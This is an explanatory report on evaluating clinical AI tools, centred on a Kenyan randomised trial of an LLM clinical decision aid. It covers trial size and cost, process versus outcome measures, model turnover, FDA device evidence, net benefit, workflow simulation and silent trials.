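| Clinic X | 15 of 3,000 (0.5%) | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) |
| Clinic Y | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) | 104 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

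The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because more of its patients attended the clinic where treatment often fails. The trial's statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so its comparison is closer to those in the first two rows. This is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require the number of failures at each clinic.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate and comes from the trial's primary analysis, but it depends on the statistical model more than a trial's main result ideally should. With about 50 clinicians in each group, chance can easily leave one group with more patients at the harder clinics. The researchers could have prevented most of this imbalance by randomising clinicians separately within each clinic.

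Two other details are reasons for some caution about the apparent benefit. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these estimates are not independent, because the statistical method pulls each one towards the overall average. The trial also lost track of 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the control group. They were under 1% of all patients, but the whole trial had only 196 treatment failures, so the missing outcomes could have shifted the result.

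The choice of figure has affected how people understood the trial. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre gave the raw rates, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Someone who read only the raw rates might suspect slight harm, while someone who read only about the 23% decrease might see a probable benefit.

### How large a conclusive trial would have to be

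After the trial's safety board first met, the trial's sponsor, the non-profit PATH, hired two outside academics to calculate how many more patients the trial would need to measure serious adverse events as well. Agweyu and colleagues put the answer at more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death. Michigan Public quotes a more exact figure of about 139,000 from Bilal Mateen, a co-author, but links it to treatment failure.

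The formula suggests that the figure applies to serious events. If the tool cut hospitalisations and deaths by 23% from the control group's rate of 0.37%, a trial would need about 144,000 patients in total, even without a cluster multiplier. For a 23% reduction in treatment failure, the formula gives about 27,000 patients, or 40,000 with the trial's multiplier of 1.5.

A trial of 40,000 patients would need more than 400 clinicians, because the multiplier of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician. The network enrolled almost 10,000 patients in under three months, but running the trial for longer with the same 103 clinicians would not provide enough information. A multiplier of 1.5 implies a ρ of about 0.006, so each clinician can contribute no more information than about 180 independent patients would, however many they enrol. The 103 clinicians together could therefore provide at most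 as much information as about 18,000 independent patients, well short of the 27,000 needed. Randomising within clinics might lower the requirement, because part of the variation between clinicians probably comes from differences between clinics.

### What the extra patients cost

The software accounts for very little of a trial's cost. Agweyu and colleagues put the language model's running cost at $0.04 per patient, or about $4,000 for 100,000 patients. They do not give the cost of the trial itself, but they describe the work it required. Research assistants screened 17,626 people, obtained written consent from those who joined and phoned each of them twice, calling again every day if nobody answered. Two physicians reviewed each reported event. The team decided against extending the trial because of the logistics and resources involved.

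Money also limited the size of a smaller study of a similar tool in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) expected their funding to cover about 500 patients in the main sample. The World Bank and the Gates Foundation funded the study, and the Gates Foundation also paid for the Kenyan trial. By the formula, a trial with 250 patients per arm could reliably detect a fall in deaths from 20% to about 11%, but it could not reliably detect any realistic effect on an outcome that affects 2% of patients.

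Researchers can save money by using follow-up data that clinics already collect, but these data are often incomplete. The earlier study of AI Consult relied on Penda's routine phone calls and obtained outcomes for only 39% of visits, whereas the trial's own callers reached about 99% of patients. If patients who felt worse were less likely to answer, the routine data would understate failures in both groups.

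### The earlier study and its error rates

That earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), reached a much more favourable conclusion. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics. Physicians who did not know whether the clinician had used AI Consult rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

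Although the paper describes a quality improvement study, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to the tool. Randomising within clinics helps to prevent the imbalance that complicated the later trial, so the earlier study had the better design in this respect. A few clinicians left between randomisation and the rollout, and the final groups contained 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

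The two studies differ mainly in what they measured. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. Since that was a 13% relative reduction, the raters must have found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. The formula gives about 750 visits per arm to detect a fall from 55% to 48%, before allowing for clustering.

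In the same study's routine phone calls a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and confirming one of that size would take about 24,000 patients per arm. More than half of the visits contained an error by the raters' standards, but only about one patient in 25 reported not feeling better, so most of the errors evidently had no effect that the calls could detect.

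Penda also pushed clinicians to use the tool in the earlier study. In the first month, showing clinicians red alerts only slightly increased how often the alerts were resolved. After managers introduced coaching, named a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers, the effect on errors grew. The trial added no such incentives, so its results are closer to what a clinic could expect from installing the software alone.

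The earlier study may also have made a benefit harder to detect in the trial, which began four days later at largely the same clinics. Some clinicians in the trial's control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned to avoid the errors it flagged, the difference between the trial's groups would have been smaller.

### Whether better notes mean better care

*Composite measures of quality of health care* (2022), a review of quality indicators, lists several advantages of process measures: they reflect the care that clinicians give, depend less than outcomes on how ill the patients were, and do not require long follow-up. Randomisation already accounts for differences in illness between groups, so the main advantage of process measures in a trial is that it can be shorter and smaller. Agweyu and colleagues ask which main outcome would suit a general-purpose tool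 in primary care, where no outcome for a single disease captures the tool's value and a trial of serious events is often infeasible.

Raters who judge care from medical records see only what the clinician wrote. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can therefore make their care look better without changing it. Raters also cannot spot a symptom that the clinician failed to notice or record. Abaluck and colleagues raise these objections to the study by Korom and colleagues, and they designed their own study to avoid them.

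At two clinics in Kano, community health workers saw each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician on site examined and treated the same patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Each patient served as their own control, which makes a small study more informative. However, this design can compare only the plans, not their effects on patient outcomes, because each patient received only the physician's treatment.

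The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share with an error fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the model's advice. The margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 4 points.

Academic physicians then reviewed the written records of 59 of the patients and judged that the advice had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians on site saw a statistically insignificant reduction of 4 points. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of rater can change a study's conclusion. However, the researchers chose these patients because the physicians on site had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two versions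 very differently, and with so few patients, chance could explain some of the gap.

The disagreement does not prove that the academic physicians were wrong, either. Much of it concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic physicians had more training and may have given more weight to the risk of a stroke years later. The physicians on site may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets.

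Laboratory tests provided an objective check on the model's advice. After the advice, the health workers planned 27 more tests for anaemia, but only one of these patients (about 4%) had it, compared with 11% of all the patients the study screened. The advice therefore did worse than choosing patients from that group at random. A trial that counted anaemia tests as a sign of thorough care would have recorded an improvement.

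The Kenyan trial had similarly conflicting results. Its expert panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI Consult, but the specific actions in the records mostly did not improve. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with it and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so an improvement is still possible, but the results make it harder to accept the panel's ratings as proof that patients received better care.

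Automated ratings could make the problem worse. When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of physicians to rate the visits, the apparent reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. OpenAI makes both GPT-4.1 and the model inside AI Consult, so the two may favour similar kinds of notes.

A process measure is a fair substitute for a patient outcome if earlier trials have shown that the action it measures helps similar patients, and if researchers can confirm the action without relying on notes that the tool helped to write. The time at which a patient with confirmed sepsis receives antibiotics nearly meets both conditions. An expert's opinion of a treatment plan meets neither, but it can reveal dangerous advice before more clinics install the tool. The Kenyan panel, for example, judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

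## How fast models are replaced and how few are tried

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled its patients in only 12 weeks, but its results appeared 14 months after the first patient joined. By then OpenAI had released at least five newer models. Most trials take longer, and most medical AI products on the market have probably never been in one.

### How long each step takes

To design a trial, researchers choose the main outcome, work out how many patients they need and write a protocol. An ethics committee must then approve the protocol, and often hospitals and local authorities must too. Enrolment lasts until enough patients have joined, so adding hospitals shortens it. The length of follow-up depends on the outcome, however many hospitals take part. It was 14 days for treatment failure in Kenya and 90 days for deaths in the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts. Researchers then analyse the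 results and publish them after peer review.

The Kenyan team needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national research commission. Three of the four approvals have 2025 reference numbers, so this step probably took less than four months. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit, so the team avoided another application. The table lists the dates Agweyu and colleagues give for the later steps beside the release dates in OpenAI's *Changelog*.

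| Step | Dates | Days | Main GPT models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | 85 | None |
| Follow-up of the last patients | 16 to 30 July 2025 | 14 | None |
| Analysis and writing | 30 July to 16 December 2025 | 139 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |
| Peer review and revision | 16 December 2025 to 2 June 2026 | 168 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Preparation for publication | 2 to 26 June 2026 | 24 | None |

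Enrolment took a fifth of the 430 days, and peer review took twice as long as enrolment. Some of this delay is avoidable. By 25 July 2025, before follow-up ended, outside academics had used the trial's initial results to calculate the sample size for a larger trial. Researchers can also post a preprint, a public draft, when they submit a paper to a journal, which in this case would have been six months before the journal published it.

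Most AI trials plan to run for much longer. *Ongoing and planned Randomized Controlled Trials of AI in medicine*, by Andreoletti, Senkalfa and Blasimme, covers 127 trials that were under way or planned in February 2024. Their planned duration averaged 35 months, not counting the time needed to publish results. Excluding one trial planned to last 27 years lowers the average only to 32 months. This may still overstate the typical duration, because longer trials are more likely to be under way on any given day.

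Trials also take time to start. By the end of 2020, 18 AI tools had reached a randomised trial or a published plan for one, and ten of them had a published development study. The median time from that study to the trial was 1.4 years, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 2.2 years. These figures cover an earlier generation of tools and leave out models that never reached a trial. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 25 months before the Kenyan results appeared, which is longer than that median.

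### What happened to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the trial began, because GPT-4.1 had come out eight days before the first patient enrolled. GPT-5 came out eight days after the last patient's follow-up was due to end, and GPT-5.6 came out 13 days after the results.

OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while the trial was in peer review. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Software such as AI Consult uses the model through a separate service for developers, where OpenAI plans to shut off the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. A clinic that adopted the tool on the day the trial was published would have less than seven months before it had to switch models, unless it could arrange special access.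 OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, which the trial did not test.

It is unclear which version of GPT-4o the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as the May 2025 release, but enrolment began in April, and OpenAI's changelog lists no GPT-4o release that May. They may have meant May 2024. If not, the model changed during the trial.

Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

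### Devices that stay the same for years

Many medical AI products change far more slowly than language models. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced updates to 416 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Only 101 had received any update, and six reported retraining on new data. It estimated that 20% of devices receive an update within two years and 30% within four. A three-year trial would therefore finish before the device's first update in about three cases out of four.

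These figures don't include changes that manufacturers made without a new FDA submission. They may also undercount retraining, because manufacturers changed the models in another 22 devices without specifying how. But even if all 22 were retrained, the total would be only 28 of 416, or 7%.

Epic's sepsis model also changed slowly enough for a three-year trial, with four years between its first and second versions. Rapid replacement is therefore a serious obstacle to trials of tools built on commercial language models, but a weak reason not to run trials of many others.

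An unchanged model can have a different effect a few years later because patients, treatments and staff change. A hospital that already catches most cases early, for example, has less to gain from an alert.

### When a changed model is a different intervention

A trial's result depends on which patients the model flags, when the alert arrives, who sees it and what they do next. Changing any of these creates a different intervention, even if the product's name stays the same. Moving the model to a new server does not change the intervention, as long as the alerts stay the same and arrive as quickly.

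Retraining can change which patients a model flags, and sometimes makes it less accurate. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays from three hospitals. The model trained on images from a Maryland hospital had an AUROC of only 0.65 at a Boston hospital. After further training on 5,000 Boston images, its AUROC rose to 0.88 in Boston but fell from 0.84 to 0.69 in Maryland. Across all six pairings of hospitals, retraining raised the AUROC at the new hospital by an average of 0.08 and lowered it at the original one by 0.18. Training on images from both hospitals would probably have reduced this decline. A trial of the original model in Maryland would have provided little evidence about the retrained one.

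Changing a model's alert threshold changes the intervention, even without retraining. With a higher threshold, the model would miss more cases, but staff would see fewer alerts and might take each one more seriously. A trial at the old threshold can't show whether this would make up for the extra missed cases.

If developers retrain a sepsis model using clinical criteria instead of billing codes to define sepsis, it may flag different patients at different times, which makes it a different intervention. If researchers change only the definition they use to count cases, the intervention stays the same but the results measure something different.

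A product can also reach new patients or users. Wu and colleagues cite EnsoSleep, which expanded from adults to children, and BriefCase, which was at first only for radiologists and later for other medical professionals. A radiologist and an emergency doctor may respond differently to the same alert. Regulators can nonetheless allow such changes. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists retraining and adding a new patient group among acceptable modifications to an existing product.

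Even so, a result from an old version may apply to a new one, depending on why the trial turned out as it did. In Kenya, experts rated 92% of the red alerts they reviewed as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them in full. A newer model could raise the first figure only slightly and might do little to raise the second. Many patients would also have recovered whatever the model advised. This suggests that a modest upgrade would produce a similar result. However, the experts reviewed only the warnings that GPT-4o raised, and a better model might catch dangerous errors that GPT-4o missed.

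### How many authorised devices have a trial

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
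| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The researchers classed 62% of the 34 studies as observational, so at most about 13 were randomised. For 28 of the 34, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

But this method misses some trials. The researchers took registration numbers from the FDA's summary of each device, which is written when the device is authorised and so cannot list trials registered later. The only registry they searched was ClinicalTrials.gov, which is American, so they would have missed any trial registered only elsewhere, such as the Kenyan trial in the Pan-African registry. They also searched medical papers for device names, but this finds a trial only if the paper names the product.

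Linking seems to find mainly companies' own studies and to miss trials that universities run later. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 linked trials, but only eight of the 127 trials that Andreoletti and colleagues found on the same registry. None of the 34 was run entirely in one country outside the United States, whereas at least 67 of the 127 were. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the 127 trials tested many kinds of AI, including products that the FDA may never have authorised. Linking probably missed MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, which tested the FDA-cleared product Transpara.

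Other counts also suggest 2.5% is too low. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that the FDA documents for 8.6% of these devices reported a formal clinical trial. Many more devices have weaker evidence. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that 505 of 903 devices had a clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them, most often one that used existing records.

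Even if linking had found only one in ten of the devices with trials, and the true number were 340, three quarters of all the devices would still have no trial.

The FDA's list has more entries than products, because a new version gets its own entry if it needed a new authorisation. The 416 devices that Wu and colleagues studied accounted for 567 authorisations, and at that ratio 1,357 entries would represent about 1,000 products. Not all of them need a trial of patient outcomes. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, identified 465 entries as general software for processing or managing images. But the list omits models that hospitals use without FDA authorisation, including many risk scores built into health records.

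*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reports an automated search that found 6,188 studies, published between 1998 and 2024, of models that support clinical decisions. Of these, 510 (8%) included validation in real clinical settings, which is a much less demanding standard than a randomised trial.

### Too little capacity or too little incentive

New devices are arriving faster than trials. Lee and Youn counted an average of 135 FDA authorisations a year in 2020–2022 and 264 a year in 2023–2025, with 331 in 2025 alone. Han and colleagues found an average of about 14 randomised trials a year, and Ceccarelli and colleagues, who used different inclusion rules, found only six. Even before the recent surge, the FDA authorised about nine devices for every trial that Han and colleagues found, and some of those trials tested products that are not on the FDA's list.

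One explanation is that companies have little reason to pay for trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward FDA clearance more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve outcomes. A trial may also fail, and by the time it ends the company may be selling another version. A successful trial can help competitors, who can seek clearance by showing that their product is equivalent to the one tested.

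Abulibdeh and colleagues did not measure the effect of these incentives, but other evidence fits their account. Companies sponsored only 6% of the trials that Andreoletti and colleagues examined. Of the 101 updated devices in Wu and colleagues' study, 55 had gained a new prediction task and only six were reported to have been retrained. Companies evidently invest more often in features they can sell than in improving the original model.

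Research capacity can also grow when there is money and interest. *Beyond the Growth* found that registrations of AI trials rose from an average of 10 a year in 2017–2019 to 96 a year in 2020–2024. These are trials researchers planned or started, and some will never finish. The Kenyan trial shows how quickly a clinic network with electronic records can enrol patients once a funder pays for the work.

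Better incentives would probably produce many more small trials. The median planned size of the trials in Andreoletti and colleagues' sample was 374 patients. Testing 264 new devices a year in trials of that size would take about 99,000 patients, which is demanding but conceivable across many countries. Testing the same devices for their effect on patient outcomes would take 2.4 million patients a year if each trial had the Kenyan trial's target of 9,000, and more than 10 million if each needed the 40,000 required to confirm a 23% fall in treatment failure.

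## Testing a model on records and in silent operation

A hospital can reject many models without changing any patient's care. It can test each model on past records to see whether the correct alerts justify the false ones, and simulate how many alerts its staff would have time to answer. It can then run the best model on live data without showing clinicians the output. These tests take weeks or months and need far fewer patients than most trials, so hospitals can reserve trials for the few models most likely to help.

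### Net benefit

One model may catch more cases while another raises fewer false alarms. Net benefit puts both on a single scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

- TP (true positives) is the number of patients with the condition whom the model flags.
- FP (false positives) is the number of patients without the condition whom the model flags.
- n is the total number of patients.
- p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile.

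The value of p sets the cost of a false alarm. At a p of 10%, doctors accept nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm cancels out one ninth of a true positive. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis:

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 180 | 0.060 − 0.180 ÷ 9 = 0.040 |
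| Model B | 70 | 360 | 0.070 − 0.360 ÷ 9 = 0.030 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900 ÷ 9 = 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is as useful as a model that finds 40 septic patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Model B finds ten more septic patients than Model A, but its 180 extra false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding 20.

The ranking depends on p, and doctors may disagree about its value. Researchers therefore often calculate net benefit for a range of values, a method called decision curve analysis. If the two models' alerts stay the same, Model A is the best option for any p between about 5% and 25%. Treating everyone is better than using either model below that range, and treating nobody is better above it. Model B is never the best option, so the hospital can reject it without agreeing on an exact value of p.

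The less harm an unnecessary action does, the lower p should be. In *Preparing for the bedside*, researchers working on a model of postpartum depression kept the threshold below 50% because they assumed that follow-up care would do little harm. Sometimes a hospital can calculate p from data. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that selects patients at Stanford Hospital for advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to say. Using an earlier randomised trial of palliative care, they estimated that a conversation saves about $8,500 in later healthcare costs if the patient is suitable and wastes about $3,300 if not. These figures imply a p of 3,300 ÷ (3,300 + 8,500), or 28%. The researchers acknowledge that these conversations are not meant to save money, but they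 had no standard measure of the benefit to patients.

Net benefit also shows how far a model falls short of a perfect one. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* describes a model for predicting a complication that can follow the repair of a bulging artery. At a p of 20%, the model had a net benefit of 6.7 per 100 patients in internal validation and 5.9 among patients from a later period. Treating everyone had a net benefit of −4.0, which implies that about 17% of patients developed the complication. A perfect model would have had a net benefit of about 17, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible benefit.

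Many developers do not report net benefit. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine-learning models in cardiac surgery, decision curve analysis is still uncommon in that field. In one large comparison that included it, machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### Alerts that staff have no time to answer

The calculation above assumes that staff respond to every alert. Suppose they have time for only 100 of Model A's 240 alerts and answer them in no particular order. A quarter of the alerts are correct, so staff reach 25 patients with sepsis and 75 without it. Net benefit falls from 0.040 to 0.025 − 0.075 ÷ 9, or about 0.017. With Model B, the same staff would reach only about 16 patients with sepsis, and net benefit would fall by even more, to 0.007.

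The hospital could instead raise Model A's threshold until the model produces only 100 alerts. If 40 of those were correct, net benefit would be 0.033, so the hospital would recover most of the loss without hiring anyone or buying a better model.

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the "realized" net benefit that remains when resources are limited. In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care but only three beds are free. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it regains some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm.

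Limited staff time can also change which model is best. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a sepsis alert with records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. A physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift but has time to check only some of them. The assistant has unused time if the alert flags too few patients, but if it flags too many, checking low-risk patients takes time that high-risk patients need. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or the top 40% of patients found up to 40% fewer cases than the best threshold for the assistant's capacity.

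The researchers compared the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.826, with their own model, which had an AUROC of 0.806. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, their model found 13% more sepsis cases than Epic's on average, and up to 22.8% more. With time to check so few patients, the hospital should flag only those with the highest scores, and the researchers' model caught more cases at those high thresholds. Epic's higher AUROC came from lower thresholds that the hospital would not use. Chan and colleagues propose an alternative to AUROC that counts only the thresholds a hospital would use at its staffing levels.

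These results show that AUROC can be misleading, but they are weak evidence about the two models. The researchers trained their own model on the hospitals' data, which may have given it an advantage. They report a difference of more than one standard error, but the usual threshold is about two. They also relied on a clinical colleague's estimates that the assistant would have a 10% chance of checking a patient without an alert and a 60% chance with one.

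### Simulating the whole workflow

Lack of time is only one reason a correct prediction may not lead to care. Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 days of advance care planning at Stanford, drawing patients from a group of 178 whose records a palliative care nurse had reviewed. They added obstacles and calculated how much of the best-case benefit remained.

| Obstacle | Share of best-case benefit |
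|---|---|
| Staff have time for only one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| Planning takes two days on average, and some patients go home first | About 75% |
| Planning takes four days on average | 62.5% |
| 30% of suitable patients decline or cannot take part | Just under 75% |
| 10% decline, staff have time for three a day and planning takes two days | About 66% |
| The same, but an outpatient clinic reaches half of the patients missed in hospital | 76% |

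At every staffing level, opening such a clinic added more benefit than adding enough hospital staff for one more conversation a day. The model's AUROC was already 0.86, so the hospital would probably gain more by opening a clinic than by making the model slightly more accurate.

*APLUS* (Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues, 2023) introduced general software for simulations of this kind. The user lists each step in a patient's care and gives it a probability or a daily limit. The software's *Tutorial (PAD)* uses the example of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that doctors often miss. It assumes that doctors read 80% of the alerts and order a test for 95% of those patients, and that 80% of the patients referred to a specialist try to book an appointment. Multiplying these gives 61%, so about four in ten correctly flagged patients who need a specialist would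 never try to book. The tutorial also cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors read only 4% of them, about 3% of these patients would try to book, however accurate the model was.

Researchers can even run a simulation before they build a model, to check whether building it could be worthwhile. *Many happy returns* (2024), a study of how hospital blood banks issue platelets, simulated hypothetical models of varying accuracy to find out whether even a perfect one would noticeably improve the process.

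A simulation cannot show how much patients benefit from care, so its designers must take that figure from another source. Jung and colleagues took theirs from a randomised trial. Past records are a poor substitute for a trial because sicker patients often receive different care. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a simulator trained on intensive care records. It can estimate how staffing and admission rules affect queues, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot estimate how a delay affects survival.

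### When another study is worth its cost

A hospital that has tested a model on only a few hundred records may wonder whether to test it on more before adopting it. Value-of-information analysis compares the cost of another study with the expected benefit of a better decision. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applies this method to external validation and measures the expected improvement in net benefit.

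Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that a model's net benefit is 0.040 and a 20% chance that it is −0.010, which would mean the model does more harm than good.

- If the hospital adopts the model now, its expected net benefit is 0.8 × 0.040 − 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.030 per patient.
- If it could first learn the truth, it would adopt the model only in the good case, for an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 0.040 = 0.032 per patient.

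The difference of 0.002 is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any validation study could be worth. It equals 40 true positives a year for a hospital group with 20,000 patients a year, and two for a hospital with 1,000. The same study could therefore be worth paying for in the group but not in the small hospital.

No real study removes all uncertainty, so *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) calculates the expected gain from a study of a given size. A study that had only an even chance of revealing the bad case and never rejected a good model would be worth 0.001 per patient, half as much as perfect information. Researchers can enlarge a planned study until extra patients would cost more than the information they add is worth.

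Uncertainty alone does not justify another study. If the hospital were sure that the net benefit was between 0.010 and 0.060, it would adopt the model whatever the study found, so the study would have no value for that decision.

In the example, the hospital also loses an expected 0.030 per patient for as long as it postpones the launch. Even with perfect information, it would need 15 months to make up for a one-month delay, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

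However, this calculation assumes that every true positive helps a patient. If doctors already know about the patients the model flags, the benefit could be zero, and a larger validation study would not reveal this. A low value of information is therefore a reason to skip another validation study, but not a randomised trial.

### How a silent trial works

A model that performs well on past records can still fail on live data, because hospitals clean and reorganise records before researchers use them. A silent trial can reveal such failures safely. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe Stanford's software for running researchers' models inside the hospital's Epic record system. A silent trial with DEPLOYR has the following steps:

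1. Connect the model to live data. Researchers train their models on a research database, but DEPLOYR collects each patient's current data directly from the record system. Programmers must match every item in the two sources, such as a drug order or a laboratory result, or the model may receive the wrong inputs.
2. Choose what triggers a prediction. This can be an action, such as a doctor signing an order for a blood test, or a timer that scores all patients on a ward every 15 minutes. The trigger determines which patients the model scores, so they should resemble the patients in the earlier tests.
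3. Hide the output. DEPLOYR stores each prediction with its time and inputs but shows clinicians nothing.
4. Wait for the outcome. A separate program later looks up what happened to each patient and pairs it with the prediction. The result of a blood test soon arrives, but a model that predicts readmission within 30 days needs at least a month. For slower outcomes, *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an earlier event that is correlated with the outcome of interest.
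5. Compare the results with the model's performance on past records, both overall and for different groups of patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends recording late predictions, missing inputs and how often the model encounters kinds of patients it does not support.
6. Decide whether to launch the model, repair it or abandon it.

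Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision on silent performance but do not propose a cut-off. A hospital should choose its own stopping rule before the silent trial starts, or its staff may be tempted to continue until the figures look good. For example, it could require a minimum net benefit at the number of alerts its staff can answer, and fix the number of sepsis cases to include. It would need about 92 cases to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, or about 2,800 hospital stays at the 3.3% sepsis rate that Tuttle and colleagues found in the Boston area. By comparison, a trial of the model's effect on deaths could need thousands of sepsis patients in each group.

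If clinicians act on a model's output and prevent the events it predicts, the measured accuracy is distorted. A silent trial avoids this because clinicians do not see the output. This advantage is partly lost if an older version of the model is showing alerts at the same time.

### What silent trials have found

Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predict whether a blood test result will be abnormal, which could help doctors avoid unnecessary tests. Over five weeks in early 2023, the models for the blood count, a common test, made predictions for almost 19,000 patients. All 12 models had a lower AUROC than on records from 2015 to 2021. AUROC fell by about 0.05 on average, and it fell most for the sodium model, from 0.79 to 0.71. The potassium model fell from 0.67 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. Random variation could explain the smallest falls but not the largest.

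The researchers suggested three possible causes: patients or care had changed since 2021, some data reached the live system later than the research database indicated, or programmers had matched some items incorrectly. They did not establish which was responsible. Programmers can correct a mismatch, but if data arrive too late, the developers may have to retrain the model without them.

A silent trial at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children found a much worse failure. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 on new ones, because it flagged every kidney.

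The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then found that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85.

The model still flagged about two thirds of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The team retrained it on the old and new images and tested it on another 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91, and the share of kidneys flagged unnecessarily fell to 46%. Testing on new patients was important because, after several attempts to repair a model on the same data, a good result may be partly luck. But only 28 of the 202 patients needed surgery, so the measured sensitivity of 97% is less certain than it looks.

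Not every model does worse on live data. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a silently monitored model for blood cultures whose performance remained stable even though patients and care had changed. It also cites a study in which calibration deteriorated while the AUROC barely changed, so a silent trial that compared only AUROCs could miss a serious problem.

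There is still little evidence on silent trials. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies evaluating clinical AI after its development that met their criteria, and few were silent trials. They cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers describe and report silent trials inconsistently and have no formal guidance on how to run them. A vendor's statement that its model passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the vendor gives the number of cases, the results and the standard it set beforehand.

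### One external validation or repeated local tests

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that hospitals rely too much on external validation. Studies of whether the model is useful should follow, but researchers rarely carry them out, so external validation becomes the last test before launch. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients, starting with past records if it has them and then running the model silently. The hospital would adjust the model with data from the silent phase before launch and repeat the test at intervals afterwards.

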